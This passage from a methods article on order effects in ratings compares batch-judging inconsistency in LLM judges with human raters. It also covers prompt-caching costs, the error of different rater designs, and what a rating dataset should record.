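The direction of the effect was clearer in Li and Ding's data. Three commercial AI judges each accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 66.6% of proposals that followed an acceptance and 73.0% of those that followed a rejection. Some of this gap would occur without an order effect, because each proposal appeared once per batch, so accepting a good one left slightly fewer good ones. That can explain at most 3.4 percentage points (1/29) of the 6.4-point gap. In a statistical model that accounted for the quality of each proposal, an acceptance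 also made the next one less likely for all three judges.

Shuffling a batch several times and taking a majority vote removes only some of the changes between batches. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, 52% to 60% of these changes remained after nine orders, partly because the same items stayed together. Even the majority of fifteen different batches disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8% to 18% of items. The single-item verdict wasn't always better, since where the two differed, the majority matched the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task.

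*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judging several criteria in one prompt lowered both accuracy and agreement between repeated calls, each in seven of eight settings. The declines were larger for the smaller of the two judges. Larger models were also more consistent in Xie and Alanwar's study, where 6% to 15% of decisions changed for models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The strongest current models may do better still, but neither study tested them.

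Giving each item a separate prompt is now fairly cheap, because providers charge less for instructions they have already stored. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens (word fragments), each item takes 100, and stored tokens cost a tenth of the usual price. Ignoring output costs, a separate prompt costs as much as 2,000 × 0.1 + 100 = 300 ordinary tokens, compared with 2,100 without storage. In a batch of 25, each item costs as much as 108 ordinary tokens with storage and 180 without.

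A scored example in the prompt can give the judge a reference point, so items don't have to be rated in a batch. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that picks a random example from the same category for each query. This gives different items different contexts, so one fixed example per category would be safer.

Replacing human raters with a model judge just to avoid order effects is a poor choice if the judge often disagrees with them. When the five small judges saw one item at a time, their AUROC against human labels was between 0.72 and 0.83 on harm and grading, which means they ranked a random positive and negative example in the wrong order about 17% to 28% of the time. Order effects among careful human raters are usually much smaller than that.

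### Correcting, redesigning or buying more labels

The variances from the first example give a rough idea of what each option is worth.

| Option | Typical error of an item's average |
|---|---|
| Five raters, one shared order | 0.50 |
| Ten raters, one shared order | 0.41 |
| Five raters, separate orders | 0.42 |
| Five raters, separate orders, perfect correction | 0.40 |
| Ten raters, separate orders | 0.30 |

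Showing each rater the items in a separate order reduces the error almost as much as doubling the number of raters, and it costs almost nothing. After that change, even a perfect correction for order effects would reduce the error only about as much as adding half a rater per item. Real corrections are imperfect and take an analyst's time, so buying a few more labels will often be simpler.

If the typical context shift is 0.1 instead of 0.3, separate orders reduce the error of five raters by only about 2%. They are still worth using because they take little effort, but a correction would hardly be worthwhile.

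Correcting for order effects is most useful when a team can't collect the ratings again. It can reduce error the most when all raters saw the items in the same order. In that case, a perfect correction would reduce the error of five raters from 0.50 to 0.40. However, these ratings are also the hardest to correct, because nobody rated the same reply after a different item. More labels collected in the same order wouldn't solve this, but a small new sample with a different order for each rater might.

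### What to record so that others can check

Besides the order and time of every rating, a dataset should include:

- a random identifier for each rater that stays the same across sessions, and an identifier for each session
- the side on which each reply appeared
- how the system chose each item and, if an algorithm chose it, the probability of that choice
- which items were for practice, reference, repetition or checking attention
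- whether raters could see or change their earlier answers, and whether a new prompt included earlier replies
- for a model judge, its exact version, the full prompt, and the position of each item in its batch.

Rejected votes should stay in the record too, and there can be many of them. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, 394 of 1,685 ordinary votes failed the checks.

When a model judges items in batches, Xie and Alanwar recommend also reporting how many of its decisions change between two random batches, and between batches and single-item prompts. Neither figure requires human labels, so a team can measure both before paying anyone to rate the results.
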